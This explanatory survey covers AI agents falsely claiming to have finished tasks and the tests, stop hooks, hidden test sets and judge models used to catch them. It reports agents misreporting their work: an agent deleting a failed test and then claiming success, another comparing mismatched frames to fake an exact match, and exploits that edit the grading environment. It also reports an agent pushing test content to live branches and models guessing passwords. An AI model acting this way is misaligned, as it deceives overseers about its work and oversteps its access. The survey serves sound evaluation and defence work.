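*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* offers two versions of this explanation. In one, the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it. An agent that admits it read only half the files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all, so training penalises the admission. In the other, the training tasks are easy enough that agents always do what they report, so training never shows whether the model has learned to finish the work or to say that it has.

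Some evidence supports the first version. According to the paper, OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, and in another 45.2% they did not mention that the review was incomplete. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked it. The training may also have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a tedious one.

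Anthropic reports a related problem in training Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks showed a login screen but supplied no password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. The company found that the guessing spread to other computer-use tasks, and it removed the affected tasks from later training runs. Flawed rewards in a small part of training can therefore affect behaviour elsewhere, though this example did not involve completion claims.

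Advani's AppWorld results do not fully fit the training explanation. If agents make false reports because doing the work takes more effort, false claims of success should become more common as tasks get harder. But among failed runs in which the agent reported an outcome, the share with false claims of success fell from 88.2% at the easiest level to 70.1% at the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made fewer calls to the apps than those that admitted failure (an average of 23, compared with 37), so they may have thought the tasks were simpler than they were. However, these were older models, and their training may have differed from that of current agents.

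Training is a plausible cause, and it could also produce the leniency and the missing rechecks. But a direct test would have to train otherwise identical models, some with graders that check the work and some with graders that don't, and compare the models' claims to have finished.

### Context anxiety

Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely when it detected that the conversation was nearing its length limit, a behaviour known as "context anxiety". They changed the harness to clear the context periodically and let the agent continue from a fresh one. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was "gone" when they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and the resets were no longer needed.

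Context anxiety causes premature stops, but not all of these are false successes, and it can't explain false success in general. In Advani's customer-service runs, false successes still made up roughly a third of Opus 4.5's failures. In OverclaimBench, all the files for each task fitted within every model's context limit, yet most reviews were incomplete. Some agents also stop with most of their allowance unused. Anthropic gives no rates for Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so the size of the original effect is unknown. Builders who added resets for Sonnet 4.5 should still test whether a newer model needs them.

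### False completion in system cards

Developers have begun to measure false completion claims. Digital Applied (2026) describes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5. Models had to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and some features did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task.

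Those are large improvements, but they may not carry over to other kinds of work. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 explicitly claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews (73.6%). The benchmark's designers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rate is probably lower in everyday use.

The two tests also differ in how visible the failure is. A failing test puts an explicit message in the conversation, so a model has to contradict that message to claim success when it summarises the session. No message appears when a file is left unopened, so the agent notices the gap only if it goes back and counts the files it opened.

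## Tests and other execution checks in software agents

Completion is easier to check in software than in most kinds of work because an agent can run what it has made, and the result does not depend on how confident the agent's closing message sounds. For example, after an agent adds a CSV export feature, a program can request a report and compare the rows in the returned file with the database.

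Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, also points out that tests, once written, run as ordinary software, so an agent can repeat them often without using many tokens. The programmer Simon Willison advises developers to make coding agents prove that their changes work by trying them out and by writing automated tests. He warns against skipping the manual trial because an automated test exists, and says he has regretted doing so almost every time.

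### What a pass establishes

A **build** turns source code into a program that can run. Many builds also check that the parts fit together, for example that every function the code calls exists. If the CSV application builds, the agent has not left a syntax error in it, but the button may still call the wrong address and the file may be empty. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that confirmed that a document compiled but checked no further, overlooking invalid word substitutions in the text.

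A **unit test** calls one small piece of code with chosen inputs and checks the output. For the export, it might call the function that writes a line of CSV with a report title containing a comma, and check that the output has quotation marks around the title. A pass shows that the function handles this input in isolation. Every unit test could pass while the feature is broken, because none of them tests the connection between the button and the endpoint.

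An **end-to-end test** follows a user's whole path, such as signing in, opening a report, clicking the export button and reading the downloaded file. Osmani would choose this kind if a team could have only one, because it is hard to pass without a working feature and can provide a screenshot of the step that failed. A pass shows that one user could export one report, but not that a report with a million rows would export or that a user without permission would be refused. End-to-end tests are slower than unit tests and more often flaky, meaning they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. An agent that encounters a flaky test may learn to rerun it instead of fixing anything.

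A **property test** checks a statement that should hold for every input, using a library that generates thousands of inputs to look for one that violates it. For the export, a useful property is that writing rows to CSV and reading them back gives the same rows. The generated titles will include quotation marks, line breaks and accents that the agent may not have considered. A pass means the library found no counterexample. But this round trip also succeeds when the endpoint exports the wrong report, or when the agent wrote both the writer and the reader with the same mistake. Reading the file with an established CSV library avoids the second problem.

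A **differential test** gives the same inputs to two systems and compares the results. Osmani recommends it for migrations, where the old system defines the right answer. The CSV export has no older version, but the report page already displays the same rows, so a test can compare the two, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as spacing. Passing shows only that the export matches the page, so if the page wrongly leaves out archived reports, the export can leave them out too and still pass.

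The choice of inputs matters as much as the comparison. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The Python version passed the agent's own checks on valid and invalid transactions. A separate reviewing model then tried a subtraction with a negative result, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL field would have omitted. The agent could have found this error itself if it had tried that input.

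These checks cover only the requirements that someone turned into tests. In another run, an agent sped up a database query and confirmed that the output was unchanged, but missed the task's limit on running time.

### Running the checks when the agent tries to stop

A developer can tell the agent to run the tests before finishing, but the agent may not do it. In experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, agents ran a recognisable checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns before editing again or ending the run. Some agents may sensibly have made several edits before testing, so an unchecked edit was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the low rates suggest that these models do not habitually check after each change.

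A stop hook moves the job to the harness. Claude Code's *hooks guide* sets out the sequence:

1. The agent finishes responding, which would normally end its turn.
2. The harness runs the developer's script, which can run any of the tests above.
3. If the script exits with code 0, the agent may stop. If it exits with code 2, the harness blocks the stop and gives the script's error message to the agent.
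4. The agent continues with that message as its next instruction, and the hook runs again when it next tries to stop.

Any other exit code lets the agent stop and shows the user an error notice. Many test programs return 1 when a test fails, so a hook that passes on that code will report an error but still let the agent stop with the export broken. To prevent this, the script has to return 2 when a test fails.

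The hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding, including when it has only asked whether archived reports belong in the file. If the hook is carelessly written, the agent would then receive an instruction to fix the tests instead of an answer to its question. Claude Code's hooks reference also describes a hook for subtasks, which runs when the agent marks an entry in its task list as completed. If the endpoint's tests fail, the entry stays open.

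An agent cannot fix some failures, such as a database that is down, and a hook that always blocks would then prevent it from ever stopping. Claude Code therefore signals to the script when the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook, and ends the turn after eight consecutive continuations. Each tool call resets the count, so an agent that keeps editing and testing can go on much longer than one that only responds with text.

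*Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"* (Martinelli, 2026) describes a hook for a Java application. The first version read the console output of the last test run. A review found that a run in the background, or one with its output redirected, looked successful even when tests failed, because it printed no failure text to the console. The revised hook instead reads the report files that the test software writes. It accepts a run only if each required report exists, is newer than every changed file, includes at least one test and records no failures.

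Martinelli's hook blocks the agent from stopping only once per turn. If the agent tries again, it can stop even if the tests fail. Martinelli calls this an enforced reminder and "not a wall". The developer still has to find out whether the tests passed, and the harness's own status may not show this. Sarajčić (2026), in *The agent said it ran the checks*, found that Codex can report a completed turn and return exit code 0 after its stop hook has run out of attempts with the checks still failing, and that only the hook's own record showed the failure.

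Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested eight gates that can send an agent back to work, using seven coding models and a selection of tasks from two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench sets hard command-line tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and grades agents' patches (changes to the code) with tests. Average gains ranged from 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and from −0.5 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The gates that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised costs by about half or more.

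These gates only sent a message asking the agent to check or continue. They did not run a developer's tests, so a hook that returns a specific failure might work better. Asking for more testing also carries a risk. In the same study, one agent told to recheck a deployment system pushed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed a task that the same model had passed without the gate. It is safer to run checks on a copy, or to have the harness restore the original state afterwards.

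### How much a passing test is worth

Suppose a developer's tests pass 95% of right patches and 30% of wrong ones. How likely is a passing patch to be right? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) × P(right) / [P(pass | right) × P(right) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong)]

P(right | pass) is the probability that a patch is right given that it passed. It depends on how often the agent writes right patches overall.

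Suppose 95% of right patches and 30% of wrong ones pass the tests. If 60% of patches are right, then out of 1,000 patches, 570 of the 600 right ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones pass. A passing patch is therefore right in 570 of 690 cases, or about 83%. On a harder kind of task, perhaps only 10% of patches are right. With the same tests, 95 of the 100 right patches and 270 of the 900 wrong ones then pass, so a passing patch is right in only 95 of 365 cases, or about 26%.

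If the agent retries until the tests pass, and each attempt on the hard task is independent, the patch that finally passes still has a 26% chance of being right. But allowing five attempts instead of one raises the chance of getting a pass from 36.5% to about 90%, and most of the added passes are wrong patches. The chance of finishing with a right patch rises from 9.5% to 23%, while the chance of finishing with a wrong patch that passed rises from 27% to 66%.

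The number of attempts also helps indicate whether a passing patch is right. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are of the easier kind and half are of the harder kind, and the developer can't tell them apart. A patch that passes on the first attempt is right 63% of the time. One that passes on the fourth is right 36% of the time, because a task with three failed attempts is probably a hard one. A harness that records only the final pass loses this information.

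In practice, an agent's attempts are not independent, because it reads each failure before trying again. Reading the failure can help, since an error message often points to the actual fault, but it can also lead the agent to write a patch that works only for the tests. Agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete.

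One remedy is for the harness to run a second set of tests, hidden from the agent, once at the end. If the second set has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a patch for the hard task that passes both sets is correct 53% of the time, up from 26% with the first set alone. If both sets miss the same bugs, passing the second is much weaker evidence that the patch is correct.

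### Audits of benchmark tests

The 30% in the example is invented, but several audits have looked for wrong patches that pass real tests. Most of these audits concern SWE-bench, whose tests come from the projects' own repositories. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix may pass them even if it is wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests and applied them to 11,041 patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents. Every patch had passed the official tests. The researchers wrote new tests to run lines related to each fix that no test had run. They also had language models write plausible but wrong patches that passed every existing test, then wrote tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth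 place.

One task asked for a change in how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches passed the official test, which used the password "secret", but would fail if the password were stored as a number. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so some developers might call this a missing precaution rather than a wrong patch.

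Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, before the main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference patch, the fix that the project adopted. They revised or removed those tests. The 19.8% depends on how well they fixed the tests, and some of the rejected patches may be valid.

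Other audits give lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an older agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The agents and methods differ, and an auditor who searches harder finds more wrong patches. An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened the tests for 10 of the 500 tasks, while Yu and colleagues strengthened them for about half.

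Tests can also reject valid solutions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening in which 93 developers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for this risk. That screening produced SWE-bench Verified, but a year later 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. The paper also cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. A stop hook has the same weakness if the agent can edit the hook or its tests.

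Experts have examined these benchmarks for years. The tests in an ordinary company's repository have usually had less scrutiny, so it would be optimistic to assume that fewer wrong patches pass them.

### Tests written by the agent

Often no test exists for the requested feature, so the agent writes one. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests separate right patches from wrong ones. They gave 619 coding tasks to 12 combinations of model and harness, then ran the resulting tests on 82,579 patches by other agents. The official tests determined which patches counted as right.

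The table gives the results for four models. The last three columns come from applying Bayes' rule to these results, assuming that 60% or 10% of patches are right and counting any run without a clear verdict against the tests. The top row is the invented example.

| Tests written by | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Passing patch is right (60% right) | Passing patch is right (10% right) | Failing patch is right (60% right) |
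|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 70% | 83% | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 87% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 88% | 34% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 85% | 30% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 82% | 25% | 32% |

A pass on these tests is about as informative as a pass in the invented example, but a failure is much less informative. Almost half the patches that GPT-5.6-sol's tests reject are correct, so an agent that acts on a failure will often start repairing code that already works. A completion check can cause overrun in this way.

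An agent's tests are usually judged by whether they fail on the original faulty code and pass on the reference patch, but tests that do both can still be poor. GPT-5.6-sol's tests did both on 59.3% of tasks. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.2% of tasks, which was the best of the 12 results. This second standard is strict because a task has about 133 patches on average, and one wrong verdict is enough to fail it.

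Both errors appeared in one task, in which a web server failed to start when its default setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require. It therefore accepted some patches that fail the official tests and rejected some that pass them. The bug report specified neither behaviour, so a reader could reasonably side with the agent's test on either point. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks on which every model wrote adequate tests, so the rates would probably be better on everyday work.

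Zhang, Bai and colleagues asked a related question: how well can an agent write a test before anyone has attempted the task? They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of attempts and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.8. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

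The researchers used one model, GLM-5.2, in seven ordinary harnesses and in their own, Veritas. Veritas lists what evidence the test will have when it runs, supplies rules that the task leaves unstated, and gives advice on writing tests, such as checking an error's type rather than its exact wording. They counted a missing verdict as an error. On SWE-bench Verified, κ ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 in the ordinary harnesses and was 0.72 in Veritas. On Terminal-Bench, it was 0.39 in the best ordinary harness and 0.47 in Veritas. When the agents delivered a working test, they mostly erred by rejecting correct work, which is also why failures in the table above are hard to interpret.

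All eight harnesses also ran each new test on work known to be wrong, such as the task's starting state. If the test passed, the agent had to rewrite it. The CSV agent can do the same by running its export test before building the export, since a test that already passes can't show that the feature exists.

Passing the agent's own tests is evidence that a patch is right, and raises the odds by a factor of three to five in the table. Better tests seem to help more. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test-writing, chosen by how well the tests separated right patches from wrong ones, and the model wrote better tests and also fixed more bugs on three benchmarks. But if an agent misreads the request and bases both its code and its test on that misreading, the code will pass the test, and the average rates do not show when this has happened.

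### When the agent builds its own acceptance test

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several models in several harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4. They read through every failure of one pairing, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, which failed 45 of 63 tasks. In 35 of those 45 failures, the agent ended with a final report in which it stated that it had verified every requirement.

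In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its checks but blamed something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test code, and stopped. The official grader failed the work on that point each time. These three cases resemble those of the robot agents that had an image of their failure and still declared success. The researchers report no such warning in the other 32 cases, which suggests that the agent's checks did not measure what the grader measured.

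Li and colleagues call the failure structural because none of the harnesses shows the agent the grader's acceptance test. The agent has to build its own test and use that as evidence for its final claim.

The main example is a task to design the chip for an 8-bit game console. The chip's simulated video output had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel, but the agent received only a test program for the console. It therefore wrote its own software model of the console and compared the model's picture with the chip's.

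At first the agent found real faults in the chip and repaired them, and the number of mismatched pixels fell by a factor of more than 100. Then it stopped repairing the chip and changed which frames it compared. It kept the chip's output at frame 40, advanced its own model to frame 60, and got a mismatch of zero. It took this as proof that the chip's picture was exact.

The harness then prompted the agent to recheck every requirement. The agent spent seven more turns rechecking with the same comparison and again reported an exact match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440, and the task allowed none. The recheck prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, and it never determined the outcome in the pairs of runs that the researchers compared closely.

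The same model passed this task in another harness, DeepSeek Harness. It again had to build its own comparison, and the mismatch again reached zero, but this time because the agent had removed the remaining fault. The lack of the official test therefore can't fully explain the earlier failure. The agent also has to keep its comparison fixed while it changes the work. Each pairing attempted each task once, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two harnesses. The 35 reports come from a single pairing with a low success rate, and stronger models may behave differently. GPT-6 Astra solved 38 of the 63 tasks in its best harness.

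Benchmark designers hide the grader from the agent on purpose, but a developer doesn't have the same reason to. For the CSV export, the developer can give the agent the script that downloads three known reports and hold back a few other reports for a final check.

When the agent must write its own comparison, the harness can at least prevent it from quietly replacing one that failed. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes a harness that would record each failed comparison with the result the agent expected, show any unresolved ones when the agent claims to be finished, and clear them only when the same comparison passes on the changed work. In the console task, a zero from comparing frame 40 with frame 60 would not have cleared a mismatch at matching frames, because the two comparisons are different.

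## Another model as judge in coding, web and computer-use agents

Writing a test for every request takes work, and some requests, such as finding a hotel that would suit elderly parents, are hard to check with a program. A harness can instead ask a judge model whether the task is finished. The judge may be a different model from the agent's, or the same model in a fresh conversation.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends a second agent for code review because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased and is not influenced by the main agent's reasoning. Some evidence supports this. Models often rate an action more favourably when it appears to be their own, and in RUIBench a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the robot agents' false claims. But a judge built on the same model may misread the request in the same way as the agent, and it may be swayed by the agent's arguments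 if it reads the agent's conversation.

### What the judge can examine

Suppose the CSV agent reports that the export works. A judge that reads the conversation can see which tests the agent ran and what they printed. A judge with screenshots can also see whether the button appears on the page. A judge with tools can sign in, download a report and open the file.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, uses its title term only for judges that run their own checks and base their verdicts on the results. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, uses such a judge. For each run, it starts a new agent in a separate process with no shared history. That agent opens the finished files and looks through the record of the work.

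Such access helps. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 recorded runs of web searches, file and database work, and office tasks. It scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of passed runs that had succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that the judge passed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Judges with tools and a live environment scored 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the record. They still reached only 0.72, but the two models tested with tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, were not the strongest available.

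A program that reads the application's state directly can judge whether a task is finished more accurately than a model looking at the screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programmed checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, while a model judging from screenshots matched on 95. A screenshot of a terminal window, for example, shows only a small part of a program's output, so the model had to infer the rest.

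Long runs also produce more screenshots than most models can accept. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) sent judges up to several hundred at once, about 500 megabytes of data, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. The form of the evidence also affects how often a judge agrees with people. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the same judge rate the same web runs in different ways. When the judge first wrote down what each screenshot showed and then worked from those notes, it agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length. When it worked from the images, it agreed on 58% to 72%. The judge had to decide both whether the answer completed the task and whether the agent had seen evidence for it, so the gap may be smaller for completion alone. Notes can also omit evidence, as in one case where they left out details of a product photo that supported the agent's answer.

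The same study shows that a judge reading only the final answer would miss gaps in the evidence behind it. Google's Gemini agent gave an answer that appeared to complete the task in 83.2% of cases, but what it had seen on the websites fully supported the answer in only 48.6%.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that even judges that had used tools to gather the right evidence could defer to an earlier, false verdict mentioned in their instructions.

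### Claude Code's `/goal` command

Anthropic added `/goal` to Claude Code in May 2026. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. The user types the command and a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition also serves as the agent's instruction, and work starts at once.
2. When the agent finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, the evaluator. If a sub-agent or background command is still running, the harness postpones the check.
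3. The evaluator returns a verdict and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. If it is "met", the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", the harness clears the goal and records it as failed.
4. If the agent keeps replying to the evaluator without using a tool for several turns in a row, the harness halts the loop and warns the user. The goal stays set, and checking resumes after the user's next message.

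VentureBeat's launch report described only two verdicts, done and not done. The "impossible" verdict lets the agent stop when it can't reach the goal. Without it, an agent could keep trying new commands indefinitely, since the halt in step 4 applies only when it stops using tools. But the evaluator bases this verdict on the same conversation, so an agent that describes a hard task as hopeless might persuade the evaluator to end the task too early.

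A user can limit the run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, and the evaluator then judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit. There is no separate verdict for this, so a goal that ends at its limit could count as achieved. The user should therefore read the reason as well as the verdict.

The main weakness of `/goal` is that the evaluator cannot run commands or read files, so it can only judge what the agent has put into the conversation. Suppose the condition is that three known reports download with the right rows. The evaluator can read the output if the agent runs the comparison script, but if the agent only writes that it checked the files and they match, the evaluator can do no more than ask for proof. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as passing tests.

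Even real output can mislead the evaluator. The agent that designed a game-console chip got a mismatch of zero by comparing the wrong frames, and an evaluator reading that conversation might well have accepted the result. `/goal` is therefore better at catching an agent that stops without showing evidence than one whose evidence is wrong. To guard against wrong evidence, a developer can add a stop hook that runs a script the agent cannot edit.

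OpenAI had released a similar command a few days earlier, but its version lets the model doing the work mark the goal as complete. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that separating the builder from the judge is sound design. He thought the loop was best suited to tasks with a verifiable end state, such as fixing a broken test suite, and preferred to have a human decide when the work needs design judgement.

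### Earlier judges of web agents

Most research on judge models concerns runs that have already ended. The verdict counts towards a benchmark score or serves as a training reward, but a harness could also use it to decide whether to stop a live run.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two widely used judges. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives the agent's final answer and screenshots (only the latest 30 if there are too many), but not the list of actions. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, scores each screenshot for relevance, and judges from the most relevant ones and the full list of actions. It leaves out the final answer, which may contain false claims. In one comparison, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and WebVoyager's judge on 78.7%.

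The results were less favourable in AgentRewardBench, which collected 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks and had experts label them. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were failures according to the experts. However, when Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 of the runs labelled as successes, they considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and it chose one with a phone screenshot.

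### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues built their own judge, the Universal Verifier, and published it in April 2026. It starts by writing a rubric from the user's request alone, before it sees the run. Each criterion is worth a number of points. Mistakes at this stage affect everything that follows, and the researchers found several kinds in rubrics written by models:

- Some criteria asked for things the user had not requested. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also demanded ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under a corrected rubric it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.
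- Some criteria penalised the same mistake twice. An agent had to find the net worth of the member of two boy bands with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. The revised verifier takes points off for the wrong name but not for the lookup.
- Some criteria were tailored to what the agent had done. This happened when a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, so the verifier now does these separately.
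- Some criteria applied only in certain circumstances. A request for the price of a window seat on a direct flight has no answer if there is no direct flight. The verifier marks such criteria as conditional and leaves them out if the condition turns out not to hold.

The verifier gives each run two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

r_proc = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

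In the flight task, the agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted and the score would have been 9/9.

The outcome score, r_out, is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. It differs most from the process score when something outside the agent's control blocks the agent. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page without a password can get full marks for process and 0 for outcome. The outcome score is the relevant one for deciding whether a task is finished. The process score helps a developer decide whether to improve the agent or give it a password.

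The verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, then picks the most relevant few for each as evidence. A page that the agent visited early in a long run can therefore still count towards the criterion it supports. In one typical run, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected ten screenshots and made 65 model calls in total, many of them in parallel.

It also scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and statements and then with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores can expose false claims. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

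The last check is for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. For example, an agent asked to compare shipping options for a car part also added the part to the shopping cart. An unrequested action like this lowers the process score in proportion to its seriousness and almost always makes the outcome a failure.

### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

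Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The published rates imply that only about 17% of the Browserbase runs were successes, so a judge that rejected every run would be right 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues applied to agents' tests, corrects for this. If people pass a share a of the runs and the judge passes a share b, they would agree by chance on a share

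p_e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The judge that rejects everything has b = 0, so p_e is 83%. It also agrees with people 83% of the time, so its κ is 0. The Universal Verifier was right on 88% of these runs, and its κ was 0.58.

The table compares the judges' outcome verdicts. A false positive is a failed run that the judge passes, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejects. Each cell gives the in-house figure first and the Browserbase figure second.

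| Judge | Model | κ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |

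With a newer model, the older judges passed fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model.

The researchers also say that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this depends on which labels are used. The Browserbase annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and could change their minds. The table uses their final labels. Against their initial labels, the verifier's κ was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had called successes. The in-house figures may be optimistic too, since the researchers used those 140 runs to develop the verifier and the annotators followed the same principles.

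The changed labels are not necessarily worse, though. Annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had pointed out a problem. In one run, the agent found the right page of neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, but never gave the list to the user. The annotator at first thought the run was close to correct.

The choice of judge can change a benchmark result considerably. Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to WebVoyager's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. For an agent based on GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%.

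Suppose a harness used the verifier to end live runs, and the agent finished 10% of a set of hard tasks. With the in-house error rates, about 88% of the runs that the verifier passed would be real successes, compared with only about 49% with the Browserbase rates. With either set of rates, the verifier would send nearly a third of the successful runs back for more work, which risks overrun.

### The CUA-Universe judge

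*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) achieved higher agreement with a simpler judge. It generates tasks in 16 desktop applications, where agents can use both the screen and typed commands. The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the instruction, a condensed record of the actions and up to 15 screenshots. It scores each run from 0 to 1, and a run passes at 0.75. For tasks that produce a file, the judge gives command output more weight than screenshots, because an application may not refresh its display after a command changes the file.

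Three annotators reviewed 480 runs the judge had passed and 480 it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They counted 475 of the passed runs as full successes and five as partial successes. Of the rejected runs, they counted 25 as full successes, 406 as partial successes and 49 as failures. When the results were weighted to match how often the judge passes runs in each application, its agreement with the annotators was 97.0% (κ = 0.94).

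The large number of partial successes makes this result more impressive, because the judge had to tell nearly finished work from finished work. However, no program checked the state of the applications, so the figures measure the judge's agreement with people. The researchers also used this judge to select their training data and score their own model, which gave them an interest in the result.

### Why judges did poorly on customer-service runs

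In Advani's experiments on tau2-bench, no judge reached an AUROC above 0.65 when separating false successes from genuine ones. The results above are easier to compare with this on a common scale. If a judge only passes or rejects, its AUROC is the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects:

| Judge and runs | Successes passed | Failures rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
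| CUA-Universe's judge | 96% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Universal Verifier, in-house labels | 68% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase, second labels | 69% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase, first labels | 38% | 95% | 0.67 |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, in-house labels | 76% | 55% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | – | – | 0.64 |

The gap is large at the top of the table but nearly disappears for the Universal Verifier when the annotators had not seen its verdict.

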